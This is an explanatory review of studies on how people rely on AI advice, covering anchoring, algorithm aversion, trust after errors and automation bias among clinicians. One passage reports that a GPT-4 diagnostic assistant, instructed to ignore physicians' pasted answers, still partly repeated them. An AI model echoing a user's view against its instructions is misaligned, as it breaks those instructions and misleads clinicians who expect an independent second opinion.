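Röseler and colleagues later tested whether time affects anchoring in four preregistered studies, with 898 participants and no AI, and found no effect in any of them. Not all four were strong tests. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that was about double or half the true length, and the high hints produced estimates 1,567 km longer on average. Half the participants had a limit of about two minutes for 30 rivers, but most of them answered fewer questions. They spent roughly as long on each river as everyone else and did not report feeling more hurried. In two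 other studies, which used unusual ways of answering, the anchoring effect largely disappeared. The remaining study was the clearest test. It used standard estimation questions with a time limit for each, and found an anchoring effect that did not change with time.

Overall, there is little evidence that extra time alone stops people from anchoring. Professionals may behave differently, and Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI influenced pathologists somewhat more when they worked against a countdown.

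### AI first, AI second or AI on request

*The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* describes three ways radiologists already use AI, which differ in when the radiologist sees its results. An AI used as a first reader picks out possible abnormalities for the radiologist to check. A concurrent reader shows its results while the radiologist examines the images, and a second reader shows them only after the radiologist has finished.

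Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the concurrent and second-reader arrangements with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start. The other eight recorded their own answers first and could then revise them after seeing the AI's results. The researchers took the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists as the correct answer, and deliberately chose X-rays on which those radiologists had often disagreed.

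| | AI shown at once | AI shown after own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Findings flagged by the AI that radiologists also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Median time per image | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |
| Images on which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

*For the kinds of finding on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least.

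Recording an answer first made the radiologists less likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, so it didn't make them better at judging the AI's advice, even though researchers often propose this workflow as a remedy for over-reliance. The AI was 94% accurate overall, better than either group, so ignoring it could also cause errors. The study included only 19 people, so the differences of two to four points in accuracy are very uncertain.

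The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer later changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, and revised about 5% of those that the AI contradicted. Their first answers may have anchored them. They may also have been unwilling to reopen finished work, which is closer to the explanation Fogliato and colleagues favour.

The best evidence of a bias comes from how the system flagged findings. It showed a confidence score for every finding but added a red triangle only when the score was 60% or higher. Scores of 59% and 61% mean almost the same thing, so a radiologist who weighed the scores sensibly would hardly react to the triangle. Radiologists who saw the AI's output at once reported 20% of the findings that scored just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. Those who answered first reported 25% and 40%. They had given nearly all their answers before seeing any triangles,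 so their 15-point increase mostly reflects real differences between the findings. The other group's increase was 13 points larger, and the triangle probably caused that difference. The effect came mainly from non-urgent findings. Among flagged findings that needed immediate care, the two groups reported similar shares (67% and 65%).

A later trial found more favourable results for seeing the AI's answer first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the AI's analysis and revising their answers. The difference between 85% and 82% could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the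 AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

This doesn't show that anchoring on the AI is harmless. The AI alone scored 87%, so anything that moved physicians towards its answers would tend to raise their scores. The order also changed the AI's advice, because physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the cases where the physician had answered first, compared with 3% where the AI went first. The AI had instructions to ignore the physician's answers, but its second opinion still partly repeated them. In the veterinary study, by contrast, the AI's output was the same for both groups.

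There is less evidence on showing the AI's answer only on request. Fogliato and colleagues summarise earlier experiments with lay participants in which this and similar measures reduced reliance on the AI and improved performance, but took more time. Showing answers on request also makes comparisons harder, because people will probably ask mainly when they are unsure. A high rate of agreement with the AI could then reflect the difficulty of those cases as much as any anchoring.

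### Marking a student's paper beside an AI-detection score

The AI's output can affect a judgement even when it answers a different question. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, asked 214 university teachers to mark the same Chinese paper on online education. Before reading it, the teachers saw a report from a fictitious detection system, which put the paper's AI-written content at either 7% or 87%. Every version of the paper contained the same four sentences, which were formulaic but had no obvious errors. For half the teachers, these sentences were in red and the report's wording drew attention to them.

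| Average rating | 7%, no red | 7%, red | 87%, no red | 87%, red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark out of 100 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 60.6 | 51.6 |
| Originality (1–7) | 4.39 | 4.19 | 2.89 | 2.12 |
| Language (1–7) | 5.73 | 5.19 | 4.05 | 2.89 |
| Logical structure (1–7) | 4.49 | 4.37 | 3.53 | 2.89 |

Du and colleagues describe the score as an anchor, but a score of 87 pulled the teachers' marks down and a score of 7 pulled them up. A purely numerical anchor, like the number on the wheel of fortune, would have had the opposite effect, so the teachers were responding to what the score meant.

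Some of that response may be reasonable. A teacher who thinks software wrote a paper has grounds for giving it less credit for originality, and may also lower the overall mark as a penalty. Authorship does not affect how well an argument is organised, yet ratings of logical structure fell by about one point on the seven-point scale with the higher score, and by a further 0.6 when the red sentences were added. However, the teachers' ratings of originality, language and structure were so closely related that they may all reflect one general impression of the paper.

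The red sentences had little effect on the mark when the score was 7%, but lowered it by nine points when the score was 87%. This fits the idea that suspicious teachers look for evidence to support their suspicion, but the experiment did not record what they looked at, and the red text was itself a further warning from the system. Marks clearly differed between the two scores, but because no group marked the paper without a report, some of the difference could come from the 7% score reassuring teachers and raising their marks. Real reports often give less extreme scores, and only 16 of the 214 teachers had used such tools before.

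### Radiology residents who revised their readings

A person can also keep the same answer but become more confident in it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had ten radiology residents with 3 to 12 months' experience of breast imaging rate 223 breasts on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion that here ran from 1 to 5. The residents also rated their own confidence. Four weeks later they reviewed the breasts again, this time seeing both the AI's output and their own earlier answers.

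| Result of the second look | Readings, of 2,230 |
|---|---|
| Category changed | 216 (9.7%) |
| Only confidence changed | 325 (14.6%) |
| Neither changed | 1,689 (75.7%) |

When residents changed the category they had assigned, they usually moved toward the AI's assessment. When the AI reported high suspicion, they raised 63 ratings and lowered 3, and when it found nothing, they raised 12 and lowered 67. Of the 216 changes, 131 brought the resident closer to the consensus of two expert radiologists and 80 took the resident further away. In 37% of these changes, residents said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and in 32% they said they had trusted it over their first judgement.

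When only their confidence changed, residents cited trust in the AI 83% of the time and an overlooked finding 6% of the time. It looks as if they were reassured without looking at the image again, but the questionnaire may exaggerate this. The only other choice was "other/unclear", so a resident who felt surer because the AI agreed had no suitable option. Becoming surer when the AI agrees can be rational. If a resident is 80% sure and an independent system that is right 85% of the time agrees, the probability that the resident is right rises to about 96% by Bayes' rule.

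It is harder to say whether the extra confidence was justified. Of the 325 times residents changed only their confidence, 200 came after the AI had found nothing, when reassurance would be harmful if the AI had missed a cancer. The AI had analysed only the ordinary two-dimensional mammograms, while the residents also had three-dimensional images. Across all readings, average confidence rose from 3.95 to 4.16 on a five-point scale, but exact agreement with the experts rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%, which could be chance. Agreement improved more on the suspicious cases, which matter most for patients. Of the readings that the experts rated 4 or 5, residents gave one of those ratings to 72% on the first look and 82% on the second.

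*Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation* similarly reports that residents gave higher scores for the likelihood of cancer with the AI's help, but that their final categories did not change significantly.

Like the pathology experiment, the mammogram study had no group that reviewed the cases again without AI, so some of the changes, including the rise in confidence, might have happened anyway. The residents could also see their earlier answers, which probably discouraged them from changing their minds. The 9.7% is how often they revised a judgement they had already made. A resident who saw the AI's output before forming any view might be influenced more.

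## How early performance and noticeable errors change later reliance

People who work with an AI for months see it succeed and fail many times, and this record affects how they treat its next answer. An error can change their reliance only if they notice it, so its effect depends heavily on error salience, which is how easily an evaluator notices the AI's mistakes. A radiologist who sees an AI mark a shirt button as a tumour recognises the error at once, but may work for years without learning that the same AI misses one faint cancer in ten.

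### Giving up a better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduced the term and reported five studies, all with lay participants. In the first, 361 people acted as university admissions officers and used real application data to predict how well former business students had done, as a percentile of their class. A statistical model made predictions from the same data.

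The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. In 15 practice cases, one group made forecasts and then learned the true results, another saw the model's forecasts and the true results, and a third did both. The fourth group had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more cases, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the true result. *An example data analysis*, which reworks the published data, gives the number in each group who chose the model. The last two columns show participants' average later estimates of how often they and the model came within 5 percentiles.

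| What they saw in practice | Chose the model | Estimated hit rate of the model | Estimated hit rate of their own forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 of 91 (65%) | 47% | 37% |
| Their own results | 57 of 90 (63%) | 48% | 27% |
| The model's results | 23 of 90 (26%) | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 37% | 32% |

Of the 180 people who had seen the model perform, 136 (76%) chose their own forecasts over the model's, even though the model was more accurate. Its forecasts were off by about 22 percentiles on average, and the participants' by about 27. Relying on the model would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts.

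The other studies found similar results with a different forecasting task, and when participants chose between the model's forecasts and another person's. Across all five studies, 83% of participants who watched both the model and the human make forecasts saw the model do better. Even these people chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although in one of the four studies that allowed this comparison, the difference could have been due to chance. The effect was sometimes much smaller than in the first study. In the largest study, 1,036 people predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, and the model's errors were about half the size of theirs. Among those who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

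Participants in the first study were right to lose confidence in the model. It came within 5 percentiles only about 18% of the time, so a typical participant watched it miss that target in about 12 of 15 cases. These results therefore don't show that a single mistake puts people off an algorithm. People without practice expected a hit rate of 47%, and those who had seen the model perform still overestimated it.

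Participants hit the target about 14% of the time, but those who had seen only the model's results estimated their own rate at 33%. Their mistake was to compare the model's actual record with an untested opinion of their own ability. That can't explain the choices of the group who saw both sets of results. On average, they rated the model slightly higher than themselves, but most still bet on themselves.

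One possible reason is that people expect humans to improve and algorithms to repeat their errors. Participants in the later studies rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven studies that consumers avoided algorithmic advice partly because they assumed algorithms cannot learn from mistakes. But in the second study by Dietvorst and colleagues, the human forecasters hardly improved. Their average error fell from 29.1 percentiles in the 15 practice cases to 28.6 in the ten that followed.

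Participants also had to commit to one forecaster for every remaining case. In most work with decision support, people can decide case by case, as when a radiologist follows an AI on one scan and overrules it on the next.

### How far one error should lower trust

A simple Bayesian calculation gives a standard for judging such reactions. Suppose an evaluator begins with no idea how accurate a system is, and treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely. If the cases are alike and the system doesn't change, the best estimate of its accuracy is:

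(successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

| Successes before the first error | Estimate before the error | Estimate after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% |
| 5 | 86% | 75% |
| 20 | 95% | 91% |
| 100 | 99% | 98% |

One error after 20 successes should lower the estimate of the system's accuracy by about four percentage points. A radiologist who is right 80% of the time alone would still do better to follow this system than to ignore it. The estimate would fall below 80% only after five errors in a row.

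An error should still count for more than a success. After 20 successes, another success raises the estimate by only 0.2 points, because the evaluator already expected it. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found this kind of asymmetry among people who supervised a technical process with a fault-finding aid. The aid's failures changed their trust and their tendency towards automation bias more than its correct recommendations did, but that alone doesn't show that they overreacted.

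The formula also gives the same estimate in any order. Twenty successes and one error produce 91% whether the error came first or last. An early error should have a large effect at first that fades as successes accumulate. Trust in automated driving roughly followed this pattern in *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019). It dropped after malfunctions and recovered as the drive continued without errors. Telling people about the system's limits beforehand prevented the drop.

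Evaluators who already know something about a system should react less to a new error. If a relevant trial found that an AI was right in 900 of 1,000 cases, one more error should lower the estimated accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The same reasoning fits the admissions study. Suppose a participant expects the model to hit the target 47% of the time and gives that belief the same weight as ten earlier cases. After 15 forecasts with a hit rate of 18%, the participant's estimate should fall to about 30%. In the study, the group who saw only the model's results estimated 28%.

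A larger drop in reliance is sometimes reasonable. The system may have changed, for example after a software update, or its advice may have become worse, as in an experiment with chess players. Its older record is then a weaker guide to the next case. An error may also reveal a class of cases that the system can't handle, and an evaluator can sensibly stop using it for those cases. It is harder to justify abandoning the system altogether after one ordinary error in a long record, when the alternative is less accurate.

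### Expecting near-perfect automation

*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), summarising earlier research, reports that people often expect algorithms to perform almost perfectly, then quickly lose trust after an error, whatever its context or severity. In the airline study, participants with no practice expected the model to predict the exact rank of 30 of the 50 states, but it could predict only about six. They expected to get about 17 exactly right themselves, but people got about two.

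In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) had university students search for camouflaged soldiers with an automated aid. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after seeing it err they distrusted even reliable aids. Explaining why the aid might err restored their trust and made them rely on it more, even when the extra trust and reliance were unwarranted. An explanation can therefore make an error seem less important without helping people judge whether the next answer is right.

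High expectations can explain a sharp fall in trust, but not necessarily a fall below what the aid's accuracy justifies. Suppose someone thinks an aid has a 90% chance of being 99% accurate and a 10% chance of being 80% accurate. If it gets the first case wrong, the chance that it is 99% accurate drops to 31%, and its expected accuracy drops from 97% to 86%. Someone who is right 70% of the time when working alone should still rely on it. If the error comes after 20 successes instead, the expected accuracy stays above 98%.

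Some people expect an automated aid to make mistakes even before they use it. The students in the 1999 joystick experiment underestimated their aid, perhaps because the experimenters had warned them it could fail.

### Seeing strengths or weaknesses first

If people counted every success and failure equally, the order in which they met them would not affect their final view of a system. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, tested whether it does. According to a survey of this research, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), the two orders had these effects:

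| What users met first | Later errors | View of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Its strengths | Significantly more, with more automation bias | A positive first impression |
| Its weaknesses | Significantly fewer, because users relied more on themselves | They underestimated its capability |

Users who saw the system's weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but judged the system less accurately. Their caution helped because their own judgement was good enough for the task. With a more accurate system or a harder task, the same caution could have led them to reject correct answers. The result also means a short demonstration can influence later work, and vendors are likely to demonstrate cases their systems handle well. A mammography study gave radiologists a similarly favourable introduction by starting with ten correct suggestions.

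An early error makes a bad impression only if the user can recognise it. In an earlier experiment, *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) compared people who had studied entomology for at least a year at university with students who knew little about it. The 116 participants reviewed 40 pictures of insects and similar animals, each with a name supposedly supplied by an AI. Of these names, 19 were right and 21 were wrong. Half the participants saw all the correct names first, and the rest saw all the wrong ones first. They rated their trust after every five pictures.

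Among people with entomology training, those who saw the wrong names first trusted the system much less on average than any other group did. The order made no clear difference to novices, whose trust was fairly high either way because they could not spot many of the errors. Their trust was misplaced, since the system was wrong more often than right.

The difference in average trust is weak evidence of a lasting first impression, because someone who tracked the system's accuracy perfectly would show it too. If they recalculated its accuracy so far after every five pictures, their estimates would average about 80% with the correct names first and 17% with the wrong ones first. Both orders would end at 47.5%. The amount by which people changed their ratings is more informative, since accurate estimates would change by roughly the same amount in either order, down from 100% or up from zero. Trained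 participants who saw the correct names first changed their trust ratings more than those who saw the errors first. This suggests that the first group noticed when the system got worse, while the second was slow to give it credit for getting better.

### Errors on easy cases

A mistake on an easy case is more noticeable and may also seem more damning. In 2006 Poornima Madhavan and colleagues published two experiments in which lay participants searched for targets with an automated aid. Some used an aid that failed on targets they could easily find themselves, and others used one that failed only on difficult targets. Participants who had seen the aid fail on easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult ones, where they most needed its help, and they performed worse overall.

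Losing trust in an AI after it fails on an easy case is reasonable if a sound system would rarely fail on such cases. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 5% chance that its AI is faulty. If a sound AI misses an obvious fracture once in 1,000 cases and a faulty one misses it once in 20, a single miss raises the chance of a fault to about 72%. If the fracture is subtle, and a sound AI would miss it once in five cases and a faulty one once in three, a miss raises the chance only to about 8%.

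Generative AI can fail at tasks people find easy while succeeding at ones they find hard, a pattern that researchers call the jagged frontier. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how 577 lay participants reacted to this pattern. Each participant watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

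Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 each time it succeeded. A computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the drawn price rather than their bid. Under these rules, people do best to bid what they think the chance is worth. The last column of the table shows what a risk-neutral person would bid if they expected the tool to succeed as often as it did in the demonstration.

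| Error rate in the demonstration | Average bid | Bid based on the demonstration alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 30% | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 50% | $0.21 | $0.25 |

More errors lowered bids by only 6 cents, compared with 20 cents in the last column. Participants had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves, so they may have doubted their own skill or disliked the effort. They may also have had firm opinions about AI that ten examples could not change much. These results are very different from people abandoning a tool after one mistake.

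Bids averaged $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not significant. The experiment could have missed an effect of two or three cents, which is about the effect of two additional errors. Changes in bids may also have canceled out in the average, since someone who has learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for complex ones.

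Easy errors lowered participants' general expectations of how useful AI would be to them more than hard errors did. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who had seen five easy errors also bid less than those who had seen five hard ones. This second result came from exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation, but people who know little about AI may be more likely to assume that a good system would not fail at something simple. Anthis and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which people rated a system as less accurate when it failed on easy tasks. Easy errors may therefore affect what people think of a system more than whether they are willing to pay for it.

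The experiments also differed in how easily people could notice errors on hard cases. In the diagram study, participants saw every failure and then a summary of the error rate. In ordinary work, people may notice only the errors on easy cases, because they can't recognise the others without learning the right answer. An AI that fails on easy cases would then seem less accurate than one that makes the same number of mistakes on hard cases.

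In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) compared equally accurate aids, some of which made mistakes on cases people usually get wrong and others on cases people usually get right. The 901 lay participants estimated people's ages, predicted whether defendants would reoffend, or predicted whether speed daters wanted to meet again. In the first 25 cases, participants learned after each answer whether they and the aid had been correct. When an aid later contradicted them, they were more likely to accept its advice if its errors resembled human ones.

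This can be good judgement, although it looks like a prejudice against unfamiliar mistakes. Suppose a person is right in 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases and an aid is right in 84. The table shows the two extremes.

| | Aid errs only where the person is wrong | Aid errs only where the person is right |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which they disagree | 14 | 46 |
| Disagreements in which the aid is right | 14 (100%) | 30 (65%) |
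| Accuracy if the person always follows the aid | 84% | 84% |
| Accuracy if the person always picks the better answer | 84% | 100% |

A person who disagrees with the first aid should always accept its advice, but has good reason to question the second aid's. The second aid could be more useful because it has information the person lacks, but only if the person can tell when it is right. In the experiment, aids with unfamiliar errors improved people's accuracy slightly more than the others did, but fell further short of their potential.

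People can learn an AI's weak spots without trial and error. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 lay participants to predict whether people earned more than $80,000, and gave most of them an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants with the AI saw how often it had been right about similar people, and others saw its confidence in each prediction. Both kinds of information helped participants tell when to trust it.

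### Errors that appear only as a pattern

Some errors can't be detected from a single case. If an AI predicts that a patient will respond well to a drug and the patient doesn't recover, the prediction may still have been sound, because even a good drug fails some people. A doctor would have to compare many patients to discover that such predictions are worthless.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments in which 223 physicians treated fictitious patients for an invented disease. Each physician saw 60 patients, half of whom an AI had classified as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The AI's classification was meaningless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups in the first experiment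 and did not work at all in the second.

At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers defined the correct answer as the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery rate without the drug | 20% | 70% |
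| Share of "high sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| Share of "low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct effectiveness | 50 | 0 |

In both experiments, the physicians followed the AI's classification when deciding whom to treat and still believed it at the end. As a result, the average physician in the first experiment withheld the drug from about 13 of the 30 fictitious "low sensitivity" patients, and about seven of those 13 would have recovered only with it. Physicians' opinions of the AI's reliability and their general attitudes to AI did not predict how often they gave the drug.

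The physicians' treatment decisions made the error harder to see. In the first experiment, they treated more of the "high sensitivity" patients, so more of those patients recovered. At the average treatment rates, about 65% of the "high sensitivity" group would recover, compared with 48% of the "low sensitivity" group. A physician who compared these overall recovery rates would think the AI was right. To find the error, the physician had to compare only the treated patients, who recovered equally often in both groups.

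Even with that comparison, one physician could not have been sure whether the AI's classification was informative, because the average physician treated only about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. With so few patients, chance alone could easily produce a difference in recovery rates of more than 20 percentage points in either direction. A physician who began with good reason to trust the AI could therefore see equal recovery rates and still reasonably think its classification might be informative. The researchers did not record what physicians believed before they saw any outcomes, so we can't tell how far the evidence changed their minds.

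The second experiment gives stronger evidence that physicians failed to learn. The average physician left about 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated, and about 13 of them recovered without the drug. Physicians still rated the drug's effectiveness at 47 for that group and 68 for the other. Vinas and colleagues call this an illusion of causality, in which people credit a treatment for recoveries that would have happened without it.

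The physicians may also have understood the rating scale differently than the researchers intended. Their ratings for the "high sensitivity" group were close to 70 in both experiments, and 70% of treated patients recovered. If they were reporting that rate instead of judging cause and effect, their ratings for this group were accurate. But treated "low sensitivity" patients also recovered 70% of the time, so the much lower ratings for them would still be wrong.

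Neither experiment included a group that saw no classification, or one that saw the same classification from a human colleague. The researchers had earlier found similar results with lay internet users without saying the classification came from an AI, so the effect may come from trusting any official-looking label. The physicians also had no medical history or test results to check the label against, and nobody had told them whether the system was experimental or proven. They may have assumed someone had already tested it, as doctors reasonably do with most classifications they use.

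A hospital could find such an error much more easily than any one of its physicians could. For a single physician in the first experiment, the margin of error on the difference in recovery between the two treated groups was about 28 points. Combining the records of all 105 physicians would reduce it to about 3 points.

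## When experts accept wrong advice

In experiments dating back to at least 1995, doctors shown wrong computer advice have usually become less accurate. The amount of harm is harder to determine because some of the best-known experiments compare wrong advice with correct advice and don't measure how the same doctors would have done without any.

### The 26% estimate

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed the older evidence, keeping 74 of the 13,821 papers they retrieved from several fields. Rosbach and colleagues compared their own 7% rate of negative consultations with the 6% to 11% range from this review. Goddard describes the review in full in a doctoral thesis, *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (2012), and also calculates there that wrong advice raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

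That estimate combines four experiments in which some clinicians saw wrong computer output and others worked without it. Three of the experiments used electrocardiograms (ECGs), tracings of the heart's electrical activity.

| Experiment | Wrong decisions with the wrong output | Wrong decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians reading ECGs (1995) | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) |
| Residents reading ECGs (2003) | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) |
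| Nurses checking drug orders (2006) | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) |
| Residents reading ECGs (2009) | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) |
| All four | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) |

The 26% increase is relative, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 44%. In absolute terms, the error rate rose from 42% to 54%, so nearly four in five of the errors that followed wrong advice would probably have happened without it. Some of the additional errors could have been serious. In the 2009 experiment, 17 of the 56 residents who saw a wrong computer reading recommended an urgent procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 5 of the 49 who did not see it.

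The experiment with nurses fits the group less well, because it compared computer-generated drug orders with handwritten ones. Leaving it out barely changes the totals (54% and 43%). The choice of studies is a bigger concern. Goddard selected the four for their quality and similar methods, but also describes them as papers in which accuracy fell. Other studies in the review looked for automation bias and found none, so 26% may be too high for decision support in general.

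### How often right answers became wrong

The 6% to 11% range comes from four other studies, none of which had a control group. In the study with the lowest rate, clinicians gained the correct diagnosis in 12% of cases after using the system and lost it in 6%. In the study with the highest rate, physicians looked up answers in electronic sources they chose themselves, which is more like using a library than following a recommendation.

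These rates are shares of all cases, including those where the clinician's first answer was already wrong. In the study with a rate of 7%, clinicians started with the right answer 29% of the time, so they changed about a quarter of their right answers to wrong ones.

Goddard then tested 26 general practitioners in the British health service. They wrote prescriptions for 20 fictitious patients, then saw advice that was right for 70% of the patients and could change their prescriptions. Their accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%. They switched from a wrong prescription to a right one in 13.1% of cases, and from right to wrong in 5.2%.

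The rate per opportunity was much higher. In about 15% of cases, the GPs started with the right prescription and then saw wrong advice, and they switched to the wrong answer in roughly a third of those. In about 35% of cases, they started with a wrong prescription and then saw correct advice, which they accepted 38% of the time. They were therefore almost as likely to switch to wrong advice as to correct advice, and their accuracy rose mainly because the system was right more often than wrong. This calculation assumes that the GPs' initial prescriptions were equally accurate whether the advice that followed was right or wrong, which is reasonable because Goddard assigned the wrong advice at random.

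### Twelve wrong suggestions about mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to give BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms. The researchers had prepared a suggested category for each mammogram, which the radiologists thought came from an AI. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

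| | Inexperienced | Moderately experienced | Very experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average experience | 2.8 years | 5.4 years | 15.2 years |
| Accuracy with correct suggestions | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Accuracy with wrong suggestions | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |

The averages for experience come from a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023). The very experienced group had only five members and the other two groups had 11 each, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

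The study mainly compared correct suggestions with wrong ones, and nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion. The drop of 60 points among inexperienced radiologists therefore includes the loss of help from correct suggestions. Choosing the exact category is difficult without help, and Cîrlig and colleagues' residents, working alone, matched the experts less than half the time. If the inexperienced radiologists here would have been right half the time alone, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 30 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 30. The real split could be quite different, because the two studies had different readers and cases, and the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been unusually hard or easy.

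Under the Bayesian rule from the previous section, a radiologist who recognised the first ten suggestions as correct would estimate the system's accuracy at 92%. The system was right on only 70% of the mammograms that followed.

The inexperienced radiologists also rejected some correct suggestions. At the rates in the table, they would classify about 62% of the 40 test mammograms correctly, compared with 70% if they had accepted every suggestion.

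### Planted errors in ChatGPT's diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the effect of wrong advice from a chatbot, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output.

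Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional resources and, if they wished, read recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half the physicians had access to the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

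Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes a score that gives points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
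| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These scores are averages across all six cases, so they understate the gap on the three with faulty advice. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with good advice, the physicians who received planted errors must have scored about 62% on the faulty ones, 23 points below the comparison group. The gap would be smaller if noticing an error in one case made physicians distrust good advice in another, which would have lowered their scores on the cases with good advice too.

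Even on the faulty cases, the gap includes the benefit of correct advice as well as the harm of wrong advice, because the comparison group had error-free AI advice. If the physicians would have scored 75% alone, as those in Everett and colleagues' trial did on different cases, correct advice added 10 points and wrong advice removed 13. If they would have scored only 65%, correct advice added 20 points and wrong advice removed 3. This trial had no group without AI, so it can't distinguish these possibilities. It also can't show that physicians deferred to ChatGPT because it was a machine, since wrong advice from a person can mislead them too.

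Twenty hours of training did not prevent these errors. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the results don't show whether training reduced them, because every participant had received it. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a further safeguard.

### Experiments that also measured unaided performance

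Three other experiments compared both correct and wrong advice with no advice, so the harm from wrong advice can be estimated separately. The table shows how each kind of advice changed the share of correct answers.

| Participants and task | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Residents reading ECGs | +15 points | −9 points |
| GPs diagnosing skin lesions | +13 and +17 points, in two sets of cases | −24 points |
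| Medical students spotting prescribing errors | +41 points | −29 points |

The top row shows the 2003 experiment from Goddard's pooled estimate. Lindow, Kron and colleagues summarise its results in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (2019). When the computer was right, residents read 68% of ECGs correctly with its output and 53% without. When it was wrong, they read 48% correctly with its output and 57% without, a loss of 9 points. Comparing only the 68% with the 48% would overstate that loss as 20 points.

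In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, 50 GPs made their own diagnoses and then saw information from a fictitious AI. Wrong information reduced the share who chose the correct management plan by 29 percentage points, yet their confidence rose by 5.7 points.

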